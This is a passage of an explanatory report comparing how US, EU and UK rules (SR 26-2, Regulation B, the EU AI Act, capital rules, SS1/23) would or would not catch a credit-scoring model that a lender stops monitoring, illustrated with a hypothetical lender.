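The most important change for a neglected model is that SR 26-2 sets no minimum interval between reviews. The older guidance called for a review of each model "at least annually but more frequently if warranted", as quoted in ContrarianAI's *OCC Bulletin 2011-12*, a vendor's page about that guidance. Under SR 26-2, the frequency depends on the type of model, its materiality and when new data become available. For models whose outcomes take years to arrive, the older guidance also advised banks to supplement the full comparison of predictions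 with outcomes by using early-warning measures that start soon after release, like the invented lender's count of defaults by month six.

The agencies also removed explicit expectations about the role of a bank's board, according to *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a summary by the consultancy Patomak. That could matter because models often decay when nobody senior is responsible for them. SR 26-2 still recommends that banks name the people responsible for monitoring.

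On the same day, the OCC withdrew an older document specifically about credit scoring, OCC (1997). It had told bank managers they must revalidate their models regularly and act when performance deteriorated. They could review their lending strategy, manage the cut-off score or develop a new model. Examiners had found banks whose staff lacked the training to monitor a scoring model, and others whose computer systems made it hard to track one over time. Some banks had applied models to products or regions they had not been developed or tested for. The 2026 principles cover the same topics in general terms, without a list written for credit scores.

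### The case for and against lighter guidance

The agencies justify the change by arguing that banks should match the effort they spend on a model to its risk. Suppose a bank has 300 minor models and one person needs five weeks to revalidate each. Revalidating all of them every year would occupy about 30 people, who would have less time for the few models that could cause the bank to fail. SR 11-7 called for a yearly review, which could simply confirm earlier work, but some banks seem to have read this as a yearly revalidation. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, notes that the OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate models annually.

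The disclaimer about supervisory criticism is also a smaller change than it appears. In 2021 the agencies adopted rules, which SR 26-2 cites, that bar examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance. SR 11-7 therefore had the same formal status for its last five years. However, The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports that the agencies found banks often read their 2023 guidance on outside suppliers as prescriptive. If banks read SR 11-7 the same way, it may have led to more checking than its legal status required, and a prominent disclaimer could reduce that checking.

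The argument against the change is strongest for models that fail unnoticed. A bank has reason to fix a model that is losing money today, but less reason to look for problems in one whose losses will take two years to appear, especially if the model's mistakes let the bank lend more in the meantime. The 2011 guidance warned that staff are less likely to challenge results that benefit them. A fixed yearly review happens even if nobody suspects a fault, but when reviews are based on materiality, the bank itself decides which models matter.

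Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the agencies to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. She was concerned mainly with AI-enabled threats, but the policies may also hinder an examiner who finds that a bank has stopped checking its PDs.

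It is too early to know whether banks are checking their models less. Loans granted in the first weeks after the change will not have complete two-year results until spring 2028. SR 11-7 did not guarantee good models, since large banks that had worked under it for nine years still relied heavily on overlays in 2020.

### A little-noticed duty to revalidate credit scores

Regulation B, a binding US rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to keep checking their scoring systems. It covers nearly all lenders, including those that aren't banks. It defines a statistically sound scoring system partly as one that the lender periodically revalidates and adjusts as needed to keep it predictive.

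The official commentary sets no interval but gives two examples of a suitable check. A lender could calculate the delinquency rate for each range of scores, or test whether recent applicants still resemble the population used for validation. The first check would reveal both of the invented lender's loss-making cases, which the second would miss.

The penalty is also weak. A system that fails the definition counts as "judgmental", and the lender mostly loses the right to use an applicant's age as a scoring factor. This has almost no effect on a lender whose model ignores age.

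### New US documents on AI

When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they promised a public request for information on how banks use AI, including the generative and agentic systems left out of the guidance. In July 2026, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* still described the request as planned, and the agencies appear not to have issued it by December. The FDIC has published a separate request, described in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, but it concerns examinations of banks' computer systems. Stanley argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026) that banks are still obliged to deal with the risks.

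The OCC filled part of the gap on its own. *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a bulletin of 4 November, introduced a framework for the agency's examiners. Its title uses the US government's new term for AI. The bulletin confirms that the April principles still govern models that are neither generative nor agentic, so the framework adds nothing for ordinary credit models.

Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that, for the systems the framework does cover, one validation may not be enough where outputs vary from run to run, or where updates, prompts or outside suppliers change a system's behaviour. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the framework's examples of risk place real-time credit decisions in the top tier, "critical", and AI-assisted underwriting in the next. But the framework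 creates no new requirements, and its reasoning about one-off validation concerns systems that change. One validation may also not be enough for a fixed formula, because the economy changes while the formula stays the same.

State supervisors may have more influence over small lenders. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

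### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act classifies software as high-risk if it assesses the creditworthiness of individuals or sets their credit scores. This category excludes tools for detecting fraud and does not cover loans to companies. Most duties fall on the provider, which is the lender if it builds a model for its own use.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a system to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently in both respects throughout its life. The provider must state how accurate the system is and how it measured this. The Act sets no minimum and does not specify whether a credit model's accuracy means its ranking, its calibration or both. A provider could therefore report a steady AUC of 0.66 while defaults ran 60% above what the model predicted.

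Article 72 comes closer to banning providers from releasing a system and then not monitoring it. The provider must have a written monitoring plan, and must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy. If it doesn't, the provider must correct, disable or withdraw it. Fines for breaching providers' duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Banks can build the monitoring into systems they already have under financial law.

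These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 delayed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards that providers would follow were not ready.

The delay matters more because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. If the invented lender operated in the EU and released its model in January 2027, it could leave the model unchanged for a decade without becoming subject to Article 72. Retraining the model might count as a significant change, so the exemption gives lenders a reason not to update older models. The Act is unclear about which changes are significant for a model that never went through the initial assessment.

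Some simple credit models may fall outside the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 suggest that certain uses of linear and logistic regression do not count as AI, but it is unclear how far that applies to traditional scorecards.

### Capital rules in Europe and the UK

The strictest duties come from older rules about bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Some banks are allowed to use their own PDs to calculate how much capital they need. If the PDs are too low, the bank holds too little capital, so supervisors have a direct interest in whether the estimates are right.

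Under the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, these banks must review their estimates at least once a year and regularly compare PDs with actual default rates in each grade of borrower. They must investigate differences outside the expected range. High defaults in one year may reflect a downturn rather than a faulty model, so the banks' standards for judging a difference must allow for the business cycle. If defaults keep exceeding predictions, however, the bank must raise its estimates.

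The European Central Bank's guide to internal models explains how it applies these rules to the banks it supervises, and a revision in July 2025 added a section on machine learning. Banks must also submit yearly results for each capital model through the ECB's standard reporting. These results compare default rates with PDs and the current AUC with the AUC from development, so the supervisor can see a decline even if the bank does not act on it.

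The Basel standards, on which these rules are based, require at least five years of data to estimate probabilities of default, with a representative mix of good and bad years. The mix matters because even ten years of US data from the 2010s would contain no downturn.

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own capital models. It covers all their important models, including those used only for lending decisions. Its expectations, which are not binding rules, include performance monitoring against set limits, periodic revalidation, controls on overlays and a named senior manager who is accountable for the whole system.

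### Which rules would catch a forgotten model

Suppose a lender validates a model, releases it in January 2027 and never checks it again, while risk rises in both bands.

| Rule | Lenders covered | Minimum check | Would it catch the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7, now withdrawn | Federally supervised US banks | Yearly review | Probably, if the review looked at early defaults |
| SR 26-2 | Mainly US banks above $30 billion | No fixed interval | Only if the bank chose to check |
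| Regulation B | Nearly all US lenders | Periodic, with no fixed interval | Possibly, but with little penalty |
| EU AI Act | Providers of credit scoring for individuals | Monitoring under the provider's own plan | No, because the model predates the duties |
| EU capital rules | Banks with approved capital models | Yearly review | Probably, if the model is used for capital |
| SS1/23 | UK banks with approved capital models | Interval set by the bank | Probably, if the accountable manager enforces it |

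A yearly review would be frequent enough to help. By January 2028, the hypothetical lender would have six months of results on 2,500 loans, with about 40 defaults instead of the usual 25. If defaults were independent, chance alone would produce at least that many less than 1% of the time. The lender would have this evidence more than a year before the first complete two-year results.

Binding rules do not guarantee that banks will fix a failing model quickly. Most of the European banks that repeatedly failed the binomial test in Casellina and colleagues' study were still failing it in 2024, although some of those failures may have been false alarms.

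The capital rules are also much stricter about PDs that are too low than about PDs that are too high, which makes sense for a bank's safety. But if the invented lender's PDs were one and a half times too high, as the European banks' were on average, it would charge its safe band 6.5 per 100 lent instead of 5, and could lose those borrowers to a rival. A supervisor satisfied with the bank's capital would have no reason to object to the high PDs.
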